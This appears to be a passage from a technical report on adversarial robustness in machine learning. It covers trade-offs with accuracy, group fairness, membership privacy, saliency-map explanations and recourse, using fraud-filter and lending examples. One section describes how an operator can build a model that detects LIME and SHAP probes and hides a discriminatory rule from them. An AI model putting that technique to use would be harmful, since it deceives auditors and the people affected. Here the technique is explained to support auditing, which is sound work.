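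Retraining on recent data may not fix this. If the firm labels every cleared payment honest, each successful attack enters the next training set mislabeled, and the new filter learns to clear similar payments. To find these attacks, the firm would have to investigate a random sample of cleared payments as well as the flagged ones.

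## What does robust training cost in accuracy, fairness and privacy?

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered inputs. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one in the ordinary way and one against attacks of size 8/255. The ordinary network correctly classified 93.81% of unaltered test images and none under attack. The adversarially trained network correctly classified 83.51% of unaltered images and 43.51% under attack.

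If all errors are equally harmful, the robust network makes fewer errors only when attackers alter at least 19% of the inputs, and few operators face that many attacks. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that designers may decide to do without robustness if they have to give up ordinary accuracy for it. But errors are rarely equally harmful. A payment firm, for example, may lose far more from a missed fraud than from a needless check. The loss of accuracy has also shrunk. The record CIFAR-10 network is only 1.1 points less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary network on the same leaderboard. For those two networks, the break-even share of altered inputs is about 1.5%, though they also differ in size and training data.

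### A task where the conflict is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the class with probability p, say 95%, and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of many weak features equals the class times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, any one of them is almost useless for predicting the class, but the sign of their average matches the class more than 99% of the time because most of the noise cancels out.

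An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift each weak feature's typical value from 0.03 to −0.03, so the weak features point to the wrong class. The strong feature is either 1 or −1, and a change of 0.06 barely affects it.

The limit on accuracy comes from the cases where the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones. Without an attack, they disagree on about 5 of every 100 inputs, and the weak features are right. Under attack, they disagree on about 95 of every 100, and the strong feature is right. The classifier can't tell the two situations apart. To be 99% accurate without an attack, it can follow the strong feature in at most one of the 5 natural disagreements, or a fifth of them. It then follows the strong feature in only a fifth of the 95 disagreements under attack, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. In general, if clean accuracy is at least 1 − e, robust accuracy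 is at most

e · p / (1 − p).

At a clean accuracy of 96%, the ceiling rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% with or without an attack. More training data would not help, because the conflict is part of the task.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the altered inputs in this task are not proper adversarial examples. The numbers above support this. After the attacker flips the weak features, the evidence in a typical input favours the other class by more than three million to one, even when the strong feature still points to the original class. Someone who saw only the altered input should choose the other class, just as people did with the attacked photograph that no longer looked like a horse.

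Yang and colleagues argue that real images don't resemble this task. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in the L-infinity norm, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. An attacker with a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, can close only a small part of that gap. They found similar gaps in three other image datasets, after excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images.

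They then proved that such gaps make it possible for a classifier to be both perfectly accurate and robust. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. A classifier that picks the class with the nearest member classifies every input correctly, even when an attacker moves the input by less than r, because the input is still closest to its own class.

Building that classifier requires knowing every possible member of each class, while a real classifier is trained on a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple learning method always reaches 100% ordinary accuracy. Yet no learning method averages as much as 51% robust accuracy across the family. Yang and colleagues' result therefore removes one reason to think the conflict is inevitable on images, but it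 doesn't show that anyone can train the classifier they describe.

The argument is also weaker for credit and fraud data. Two applicants can have the same income and debt, but one repays and the other defaults. The distance between the classes is then zero, so the theorem does not apply. Adversarial training can still work on such data. In credit-scoring tests by Simonetto and colleagues, it raised one network's ordinary accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar benefit on handwritten digits when they had few training examples, but it disappeared as they added more.

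### Choosing a balance with TRADES

A developer can decide how much accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from a simple division of the errors:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unmodified inputs that the model misclassifies. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that a change of the allowed size could move across the decision boundary.

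Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each kind of error:

minimise over f: E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ].

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input x with label y. The second compares the model's output on x with its output on x′, the altered input that changes the output most. The weight 1/λ sets how much the second term counts. Since the second term doesn't use the label, developers can also calculate it on unlabelled data.

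Suppose model A gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.95 on the original input and 0.5 on the altered one, while model B gives it 0.8 and 0.7. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the two terms are 0.05 and 0.69 for A, and 0.22 and 0.53 for B. At a weight of 0.1, the totals are 0.12 for A and 0.28 for B, so training favours A, the more accurate model. At a weight of 6, they are 4.21 for A and 3.38 for B, so training favours B, whose prediction changes less.

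Zhang and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network at ten weights. Four of them show the pattern:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18. Increasing it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 6. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.1, going from the lowest weight to the highest reduces clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. The attack was projected gradient descent with 20 steps, so AutoAttack would probably give lower figures in the last column.

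The weight is as much a policy choice as a technical one. A payment firm that picks 5 instead of 1 accepts more mistakes about ordinary customers in return for fewer successful frauds, and it should be able to explain its choice.

### Why robust learning needs more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) offer a different explanation for the loss of accuracy, which is that robust training needs more examples. They study two classes whose inputs form round clouds of Gaussian noise in d dimensions. The clouds are centred on opposite sides of zero, each at a distance of √d, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of up to a constant times d^(1/4). One training example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. To withstand L-infinity changes of size ε, a learner needs roughly ε²√d examples. With fewer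 than about ε²√d / log d, no learning method does much better than a coin toss under attack.

A hypothetical case with 10,000 features shows where the extra demand comes from. Each feature averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with noise of 4. A learner uses the values of a single example from the first class as its weights. Each weight is then 1 plus an error of about 4, but the errors mostly cancel when the classifier adds up the weighted features. A typical new input of that class scores about 10,000, with a spread of about 1,650, so the classifier is almost always right.

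An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.5 can push them all against the signs of their weights, so the errors no longer cancel. The weights have an average size of 3.3, so the attack lowers the score by about 0.5 × 10,000 × 3.3 = 16,500, more than enough to change the answer. If the learner averages 16 examples instead, the errors shrink to about 1 and the average weight size falls to 1.2. The attack then lowers the score by only about 5,800, which is too little to change the answer.

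The lower bound does not hold for all data. When Schmidt and colleagues made every feature either 1 or −1, a classifier that first rounded each feature to the nearer value needed no extra examples, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. A similar rounding step reduced the number of examples needed on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white.

A robust model may also need to be larger. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, concludes from several theoretical results that robust training takes both more data and many more parameters. The best-known result on size is by Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Suppose a model with P parameters fits n training examples of d features each, more closely than the random errors in their labels should allow. Its Lipschitz constant is then at least on the order of

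√(n · d / P).

A model can fit n training examples with about n parameters, but the output of a model that small changes very sharply in some places. Limiting how sharply the output can change takes about n · d parameters, where d is the number of values in each example. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, that is about 154 million parameters.

The law assumes noisy labels, weights of limited size, and inputs that spread out over all their dimensions roughly as Gaussian noise does. Photographs probably vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, so 154 million parameters is not a reliable minimum. The law also applies only to models that fit their training examples almost perfectly, including the noise in the labels. A network that does not fit all of its 100 million synthetic training images can be robust with far fewer parameters than the formula suggests.

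### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks tend to overfit, doing much better on their training data than on new data. Yang and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93% of its training images under attack, but only 43.51% of the test images. Without an attack, the gap between training and test accuracy was 16 percentage points, compared with 6 for the ordinary network.

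In robust overfitting, accuracy under attack on new images peaks partway through training and then falls, even as it keeps rising on the training images. Early stopping, which ends training near that peak, limits the drop. Yang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which only early stopping, out of several remedies, helped.

They also tried dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one part. With TRADES at a weight of 6, dropout reduced the gap under attack from 43 to 26 points. Accuracy under attack on test images rose from 48.58% to 52.32%, and clean accuracy did not fall. With plain adversarial training, dropout improved clean accuracy by almost 2 points but did not improve accuracy under attack.

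Recent results on images suggest that the loss of accuracy comes more from data and training methods than from an unavoidable conflict. When Wu and colleagues added synthetic images to the training data, their network's accuracy rose by about 17 points on both clean and attacked images. Both could not have risen so far if the two goals were fundamentally opposed at this attack budget. Some conflict probably remains, because attacks of 8/255 make some CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. Networks trained for certified robustness also still lose a lot of clean accuracy. An operator with a few thousand medical scans and no good generator of synthetic ones should expect a larger loss than leaderboard results suggest.

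### Who bears the loss

An average can hide a large loss for one class or group. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes findings that adversarial training creates severe differences in accuracy and robustness between groups of data. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in every class. An adversarially trained network correctly classified 93% of cars without an attack and 67% under attack, compared with 65% and 17% of cats. Ordinary training did not produce such differences.

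A hypothetical fraud filter shows how they can arise. The filter gives each payment a risk score and flags payments that score above a threshold. An attacker can change a payment's score by up to 0.3.

| Payments | Number | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Established customers, honest | 80 | −1.0 |
| New customers, honest | 20 | 0.0 |
| Fraudulent | 100 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the filter classifies all 200 payments correctly. But a fraudster can lower a score from 0.2 to −0.1, so every fraudulent payment can get through the filter. To catch them all under attack, the threshold has to be below −0.1. The filter then wrongly flags all 20 new customers, and clean accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. Established customers are still classified correctly, so all the errors affect the honest group whose payments look most like fraud.

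The firm could try to correct this by giving errors about new customers more weight in training. In this example, the training keeps the low threshold until each such error counts more than five times as much as a missed fraud. Above that weight, the best robust threshold is above 0.3, and the filter misses every fraudulent payment even without an attack. Real data would allow less extreme compromises, but the survey also reports that adjusting the weight of each class during training reduced overall performance. Reweighting changes who bears the errors, but to reduce them the firm needs better information, such as a feature that separates new customers from fraudsters.

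Groups can also differ in robustness when their accuracy is equal. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call this robustness bias. They compared how far each group's members are from the decision boundary, and found groups at a disadvantage in almost every case they examined, including some defined by race or gender in face photographs. The filter with a threshold of 0.1 classifies honest new and established customers correctly, so a fairness check on accuracy alone would find no difference between them. But a malicious change of 0.3 to a new customer's record would freeze the account, while an established customer's record could withstand a change of more than 1.

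So an operator should report accuracy by group both with and without an attack, using a large enough sample of each group.

### Telling who was in the training data

Models are often trained on information about people and can reveal some of it. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. If a hospital trained a model on scans of cancer patients, learning that a person's scan was in the training set would reveal their diagnosis.

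Overfitting makes it easier for an attacker to infer whether a record was in the training data, because the model behaves differently on records it has seen. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the gap between training and test performance sets an upper limit on the attacker's advantage. Robust training widens that gap. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) found in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* that adversarial defences increased an attacker's advantage over random guessing by up to 4.5 times.

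Yang and colleagues' figures are enough to estimate how well a very simple attack could identify training images. The attacker takes a labelled image, searches for a change within the budget that makes the model misclassify it, and guesses that the image was in the training set if the search fails. When half of the images are from the training set, the share of correct guesses is 50% plus half the gap between the model's training and test accuracy under attack.

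| CIFAR-10 network | Gap under attack | Correct guesses about membership |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0 points | 50.0% |
| Adversarial training | 49.9 points | 75.0% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 42.7 points | 71.3% |
| TRADES, weight 6, with dropout | 26.5 points | 63.2% |

The ordinary network is not perfectly private, because an attacker who checks whether it classifies the unaltered image correctly succeeds 53% of the time. Adversarial training raises that success rate well above 53%. Dropout lowers it and also makes the network more robust, so limiting overfitting helps with both privacy and robustness. A real attacker could use the model's exact scores and might succeed more often.

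Hsu and colleagues list later studies in which adversarial training increased the privacy risk and others in which privacy and robustness reinforced each other. They call the relationship an open question.

Differential privacy is the standard protection against these attacks. In the usual version, the developer limits how much any single record can influence training and adds random noise. The privacy parameter, also written ε, limits how much the presence of one record can change the probability of any result, and smaller values give stronger privacy. Some of the studies that Hsu and colleagues cite found that differential privacy can reduce a model's robustness.

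Experiments by Hsu and colleagues show a conflict between robustness and privacy that arises even without adversarial training. Many different models can fit the same data almost equally well, so an operator who keeps a varied collection of them can replace a model as soon as someone finds an attack on it, without retraining. In tests with small decision trees on COMPAS, a data set about repeat offending, more varied collections gave higher accuracy under attack, but they also let anyone who could see all the trees reconstruct the training data more accurately. A court or supervisor that asks to inspect every candidate model should therefore do so in confidence. Replacing the model also has a drawback for the people it assesses, because a model that fits the data almost equally well can decide some individual cases differently.

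### Defences that get in each other's way

Most studies add one defence to a model and measure one property. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) built a program that combines several defences and measures the effects together. They surveyed 35 published defences and added 11 to the program. Eleven others had no public code, and some of the rest no longer ran or worked only on other kinds of data. They then used the program to test more than 700 combinations on CIFAR-10 with a small network.

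For adversarial training, they used TRADES with a weight of 6. They counted two defences as conflicting if any measured property worsened by more than a set threshold, starting at 2%.

| Defence added to adversarial training | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removing unusual training examples | Before training | Both improved by more than 5% |
| Hidden watermark that proves ownership | Before training | Conflict |
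| Pruning to remove planted backdoors | After training | Conflict |
| Fingerprint that identifies a copied model | In use | Conflict |
| Differential privacy | In use | Conflict |
| Explanations of individual predictions | In use | Conflict |

The timing of a defence can matter as much as the choice of defence. Cleaning the data before training helped, while pruning the finished network for a similar purpose caused a conflict. When the developer combined adversarial training with a watermark and the removal of unusual examples, the watermark survived better if the removal came first, probably because a watermark consists of deliberately odd training examples, which a later filter may discard.

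These results are a reason to test combinations, but they don't establish that the same pairs will conflict elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues used one data set and one network design. Their privacy setting, ε = 50, allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of up to e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, so it gave almost no formal guarantee of privacy. They also accepted differences of up to 3% from published results as normal variation between runs, so a conflict only just above 2% could be due to chance. In three cases, their results contradicted earlier work, and they suggest that the choice of technique or the experimental set-up may explain why.

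These comparisons don't include fairness. Four of the five fairness methods in the survey were for tabular data, and the program handled only images. Lenders and insurers most need to know whether fairness and robustness methods work together, but they mostly use tabular data, which this study did not test.

An operator who has to answer for all of these properties has to test its defences together. The payment firm should choose among systems with every defence in place, and measure clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, results for each customer group, and the success of a membership attack on the same version of each system. If it later changes the TRADES weight or adds a privacy method, it has to repeat all the measurements.

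The firm may also find that no automatic setting is acceptable. In the invented filter, payments scoring between −0.1 and 0.2 could come from new customers or from fraudsters who have altered their payments. The firm could have employees review these payments instead of freezing the accounts. If the reviewers have evidence that the fraudster can't alter, such as a call to the customer's bank, they can catch the fraud without penalising new customers. But the firm would have to review a fifth of its honest payments, and only new customers would have to wait.

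## Do robust models make decisions easier to explain and contest?

Someone who wants to contest an automated decision needs to know what led to it and what would change it. In 2020, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggested that robust networks might be easier for people to understand, but said this needed confirmation. Later tests partly confirmed it for one kind of explanation. But an operator can still falsify a robust model's explanations, and robustness can make an unfavourable decision harder to change.

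Many explanations of image classifiers use the input gradient, which measures how much a slight change to each pixel would change the predicted class's score. A picture of this gradient is called a saliency map. An ordinary network's map usually looks like scattered noise, while a robust network's map often shows the outline of the object.

### Why the gradients resemble the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start from a linear classifier whose score is the sum of each pixel times its weight. The gradient of this score is the list of weights, w. The L2 distance from an image x to the boundary between two classes is

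|w · x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos δ|,

where δ is the angle between the image and the gradient. For an image of a given length ‖x‖, the distance is greatest when the gradient points along the image, so the most robust classifier has a map that copies the image.

Suppose an image has two pixels with values 3 and 4. A classifier with weights 4 and −2 gives it a score of 4, and the image is 0.89 from the decision boundary. A classifier with weights 1 and 1 gives it a score of 7, and the image is 4.95 from the boundary, close to the maximum of 5. The second set of weights also looks more like the image.

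Deep networks follow this rule only roughly. Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on handwritten digits and seven on ImageNet, varying their robustness with a penalty on large gradients. On ImageNet, the typical match between map and image improved as the networks became more robust. But within a single ImageNet network, the images that were hardest to attack did not have better-matching maps. A patient who contests the reading of one scan therefore can't assume that a robust decision comes with a clear map.

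*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers another explanation. Real photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel combinations, and this part is called the data manifold. Ordinary training does little to constrain how a network responds to inputs outside the manifold, so the gradient can point in directions where there are no real photographs.

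Suppose a lender's model uses the income an applicant states, s, and the income on their tax record, t, and the two always match in the training data. The scores s + t − 1 and 11s − 9t − 1 then agree on every training example, but their gradients are (1, 1) and (11, −9). The second gradient suggests that a higher income on the tax record counts against the applicant. If s rises by 0.1 and t falls by 0.1, the first score stays the same and the second rises by 2. A training penalty on the squared length of the gradient would be 2 for the first model and 202 for the second. Robust training therefore favours the first, without reducing accuracy on the training data.

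Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small random changes, a gradient lies close to the manifold exactly when the model is much less sensitive to changes that leave the manifold than to changes overall. They then trained CIFAR-10 networks at increasing levels of robustness and compared their gradients with those of a diffusion model, which point towards more realistic images. The gradients were most similar at a moderate level of robustness. Beyond that, the networks became insensitive even to meaningful changes, and their accuracy fell sharply. The diffusion model is only a stand-in for an ideal classifier, and Srinivas and colleagues did not prove that robust training must produce this pattern.

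In their theory, an ideal classifier's gradient marks only the parts of an image that help predict its class. If water in the background helps predict "water bird", the gradient marks the water too. At best, a good gradient map would show a reviewer that the model relies on the background, but it would not correct the fault.

The norm used in training also affects the map. An L-infinity attack of size ε can lower a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training against it favours a small sum. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same L2 length, but their sums are 1 and 1.41, so this training favours relying on a single feature. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar tendency for networks with one hidden layer. The proof covers a close relative of adversarial training,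 in the limit where the data and the network grow and the attack size shrinks. If a robust model's decision seems to rest on only a few features, the developer's choice of norm may be part of the reason.

### Do the maps show what the model used?

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what the model used, which a person can't judge by looking at the explanation. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this by ranking each image's pixels by the size of their gradient. They then trained one new network on only the top-ranked pixels, for example the top 20%, and another on only the bottom-ranked pixels. If the ranking is faithful, the network trained on the top pixels should be more accurate. Adversarially trained networks passed this test consistently on four data sets, while ordinary networks sometimes failed it badly.

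The test trains new networks, so it shows which pixels are useful for the task and only indirectly which ones the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore made images in which they knew which pixels the network used. Each image had a handwritten digit in one half and a meaningless pattern in the other, in random order. Ordinary networks' gradients marked both halves, apparently because the digit appeared in the other half of other images. Robust networks' gradients marked only the digit. This is good evidence that robust training can make gradients more faithful, although real scans and photographs do not divide so neatly into useful and meaningless parts.

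Whether robust models are easier to explain depends on the explanation method. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) applied nine methods to 12 ImageNet networks and checked whether the resulting explanation maps highlighted the main object. Robust networks did better with the three gradient-based methods. They had no significant advantage with methods that use the network's last layers or that hide parts of the image and measure how the score changes. GradCAM, which uses the last layers, was among the best methods for both ordinary and robust networks. An operator who only wants a map that locates the object could therefore use GradCAM with an ordinary network and avoid the loss of accuracy that robust training usually brings.

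These location tests assume that the network should use the object, so a faithful map fails if the network relies on the background.

Two other common tests gave opposite results. In one, the highest-ranked pixels are removed, and a map scores well if the network's confidence falls quickly. Maps from robust networks did better on this test. In the other, those pixels are added to a blank image, and a map scores well if confidence rises quickly. Maps from ordinary networks did better on that one. Nourelahi and colleagues attribute the difference to robust networks being less confident in general (0.56 on average for one network, against 0.89 for its ordinary counterpart). A supervisor shouldn't use either test alone to compare the two kinds of network.

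People may also trust a clean map more than they should. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate gradient maps from 1 to 5. They also measured faithfulness by removing the pixels that a map ranked highest and checking how much accuracy fell. The last column gives results with an added step that blurs the signals inside the network.

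| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I trust the model's classification" | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Faithfulness, pictures of clothing | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Adversarial training raised trust by one point but barely changed faithfulness. Faithfulness on CIFAR-10 rose more clearly, from 0.42 to 0.49, with a slower gradient method that averages over many versions of the image. The faithfulness scores cover only images that all three networks classified correctly, but people mostly contest decisions they believe are wrong.

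### Changing the explanation but not the decision

An explanation can be easier to attack than the decision it explains. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) made imperceptible changes to images that badly distorted the saliency map without changing the prediction, as *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) recounts. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker could also choose how the new map looks. A fraudster could use such an attack to mislead the employee who reviews flagged payments.

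A small change in the inputs can change the explanation for a decision even when the decision itself is proven to stay the same. Suppose a bank refuses a loan if the larger of two risk scores, one for debt and one for missed payments, is above 0.3. An applicant has 0.51 for debt and 0.50 for missed payments, so no change of up to 0.2 in either score can reverse the refusal. But an explanation based on the gradient depends only on the larger score, so it attributes the refusal entirely to debt. If each score changes by 0.01, to 0.50 and 0.51, the explanation attributes the refusal entirely to missed payments.

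The gradient jumps because the formula has a sharp bend where the two scores are equal. Dombrowski and colleagues likewise blamed the curvature of the network's output and proposed smoothing the network to reduce it. Bhusal and colleagues derive a limit for a simple model with a single layer. When the input moves a distance d, the gradient can change by at most

C · ‖w‖² · d,

where C is the greatest curvature of the activation function. Adversarial training limits changes in the prediction, but it doesn't directly limit this curvature.

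In these experiments, adversarially trained networks had more stable maps than ordinary networks when the images contained random noise. But their maps were less stable on all three data sets when measured by comparing the change in the map with the change in the network's scores. Blurring the internal signals restored some of this stability. None of the tests used an attack aimed at the map.

A developer can train against such attacks directly by penalizing maps that change when an attacker alters the image. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) reports that this made gradient maps much more robust with little effect on accuracy. However, a stable map can still be unfaithful if it consistently highlights a region the model did not rely on.

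### Hiding a rule from LIME and SHAP

A dishonest operator can design a model to produce misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods, need only the model's outputs. LIME makes many altered copies of a record, collects the model's outputs for them and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP estimates how much each feature contributes by comparing outputs with and without it, across many combinations of the other features. Both methods run the model on artificial records that may look quite unlike real ones.

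Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They trained a detector to tell real records from artificial ones. Their system then applied a rule based on a protected attribute, such as race, to real records and a harmless rule to artificial ones, so the explanations reported harmless reasons. They demonstrated the method on data sets including COMPAS, which covers repeat offending.

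The lender whose records contain income, debt and the ratio of debt to income could use a simple check to detect records altered by LIME. LIME changes all three numbers at random, so they usually no longer fit together. The lender could apply a discriminatory rule when the recorded ratio is within 0.1 of debt divided by income, and an ordinary debt rule otherwise. The discriminatory rule would then decide real applications, while the debt rule would score most of the records LIME uses to build its explanation.

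Robustness would not prevent this. For the applicant who earns 40,000 and owes 20,000 (0.4 and 0.2 in units of 100,000), changing each of the three numbers by up to 0.02 moves the ratio no more than 0.1 from its correct value, so the discriminatory rule still applies. Such a small change also can't switch a yes-or-no attribute such as membership of an ethnic group. The decision could therefore have a valid robustness certificate and still be discriminatory. Outcomes for real applicants who differ in the protected attribute but are otherwise similar would be better evidence of whether the model discriminates than LIME's report.

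### Models built on named concepts

Some developers build the explanation into the model. A concept bottleneck model first estimates properties that people have named, such as "red wing" or "hooked bill", and then predicts the class from those properties. A reviewer can correct a property and see whether the prediction changes. Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether this design also makes a model more robust.

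Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, compared ordinary classifiers with concept bottlenecks built on the same kind of network. They used an image generator to alter pictures, either by adding noise to the generator's internal code, which varied the picture continuously, or by reversing a chosen number of concepts, such as whether a bird has a red wing.

On images of 200 bird species, the concept bottleneck changed its prediction more often than the ordinary classifier under both changes, at every size. Only the difference for five reversed concepts out of 15 remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On a data set with ten very different classes, both models almost never changed their predictions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks alter which changes affect a model but do not by themselves make it robust.

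A changed prediction in this study isn't always an error, because a bird may look like another species if five of its 15 listed properties change. The comparison also includes only generated images on which the two models initially agreed. Despite these limits, the study shows that a reviewer shouldn't take readable concepts as evidence of robustness.

Very simple models can be fragile too. Hsu and colleagues studied rule lists, which are chains of "if this, then that" conditions. They proved that when each condition tests a single yes-or-no feature, an attacker who changes one feature per record can cause many errors unless the classes are very unbalanced. Applicants can see from a short rule what they need to change, but fraudsters can use the same information.

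### Recourse and attack cover the same distance

Recourse is a change a person can make to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. An applicant with a legal right to reasons may still not learn from them what would change the outcome. A recourse method searches for the easiest change that would make the decision favourable.

Suppose a lender uses the payment filter's formula, 2a − b − 0.5, where a now stands for savings and b for debt, and approves applicants who score above zero. An applicant with a = 0.1 and b = 0.6 scores −0.9. Raising savings by 0.3 and cutting debt by 0.3 brings the score to zero, and slightly larger changes win approval. Someone who forges the two figures has to change each by the same 0.3. The shortest L2 distance to the threshold, 0.40, is also the same in both cases.

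To withstand forgeries of up to 0.1 in each figure, the lender has to allow for a false gain of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, so it raises the threshold from 0 to 0.3. The refused applicant must now improve each figure by 1.2/3 = 0.4 instead of 0.3, whether the improvement is real or forged. Honest applicants who score between 0 and 0.3 no longer get a loan.

Recourse methods and adversarial attacks both look for a small change to the input that produces a different answer. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) identified conditions under which common methods of the two kinds are equivalent. For other cases, they derived limits on how far apart the two results can be and checked these limits on real data.

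In *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) ran several recourse methods on ordinary and adversarially trained models. With the robust models, the suggested changes were larger and less likely to lead to a favourable decision. The conflict between robustness and recourse therefore extends beyond simple linear examples. Its size will depend on the perturbation budget. A suggestion can also fail because the search stopped before finding a change that would have worked.

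Robust models may require larger changes for approval partly because they exclude changes that nobody could make. For example, suppose the earlier lender, who sees both stated and taxed income, refuses an applicant whose income is 0.4 on both. The two models give the same score, −0.2. For the fragile model, 11s − 9t − 1, the nearest approval requires the stated income to rise by 0.011 and the taxed income to fall by 0.009. For the robust model, s + t − 1, both have to rise by 0.1, so the required change is about ten times as large. But an honest applicant's two incomes match, so the applicant needs a real rise of 0.1 under either model.

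A forger who can alter only the stated income must change it by 0.018 to get past the fragile model and by 0.2 to get past the robust one. In this example, robustness makes the required forgery about eleven times as large without making it any harder for an honest applicant to get approved. Recourse experiments should therefore count only changes that a real person could make.

### Gaming and genuine improvement

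A lender could reduce the conflict by making the model robust only to changes that should not affect the decision. In adversarial training, this means excluding genuine improvements from the changes the attacker may try. Good candidates to include are changes to an application's wording that leave the facts the same, and changes to a protected attribute, since no applicant should have to change one to get a loan.

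For other features, the lender can replace some robustness with verification. If a credit register confirms the applicant's debts, a forger can falsify only the savings. The allowance for forgery then falls from 0.3 to 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, and the refused applicant needs to improve each figure by 0.37 instead of 0.4. If the applicant's bank confirms the savings too, the threshold can go back to zero.

Verification does not help when true figures give a false impression. In the earlier loan example, an applicant who pays off 2,000 of debt has the same record whether the money came from savings or a secret loan from a relative, so no form of robust training can separate the two cases.

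The lender would need information that is harder to game, such as average debt over the last six months. If the relative's loan lowers the recorded debt for three weeks, the six-month average falls by only about 230. The lender's earlier formula, debt plus ratio minus income, then gives a score of 0.29, still above the refusal threshold of 0.25. If the applicant really repays the 2,000, the score eventually falls to 0.23 and the model approves, but the average takes six months to reflect the repayment in full.

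Choosing such features takes knowledge of causes as well as correlations. People who repay their loans may tend to have older bank accounts, but keeping an account open for longer does not make anyone better able to repay. A lender that lets applicants gain approval through account age rewards them for waiting. If it also trains the model to ignore debt, applicants can no longer improve their chances by paying down debt, which could improve their finances. The training data alone usually can't settle which features the model should respond to and which it should ignore, so the lender has to justify that choice to the people it refuses.

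## What do laws and standards require of those who run these systems?

A lender has to justify its model only if someone can demand an answer and knows whom to ask. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that let people escape blame for harm done through computers. She, Cooper and others later applied them to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*.

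One barrier is the problem of many hands, which Bovens also described. Machine learning makes it worse because different people may collect the data, choose the model and pick the random seed, and many developers start from a network that another company trained. Another barrier is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting. A further barrier is ownership without liability, where software companies keep the rights to their products but refuse responsibility in their terms of service.

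The remaining barrier is the habit of treating errors as unavoidable "bugs", and it matters most for robustness. Cooper and colleagues think this excuse is more plausible in machine learning than in ordinary software, since every statistical model makes some mistakes. They imagine a skin cancer classifier with an expected accuracy of 94%. The developer can count each misdiagnosis among the expected 6%, and if accuracy falls below 94% in use, can call that a bug too.

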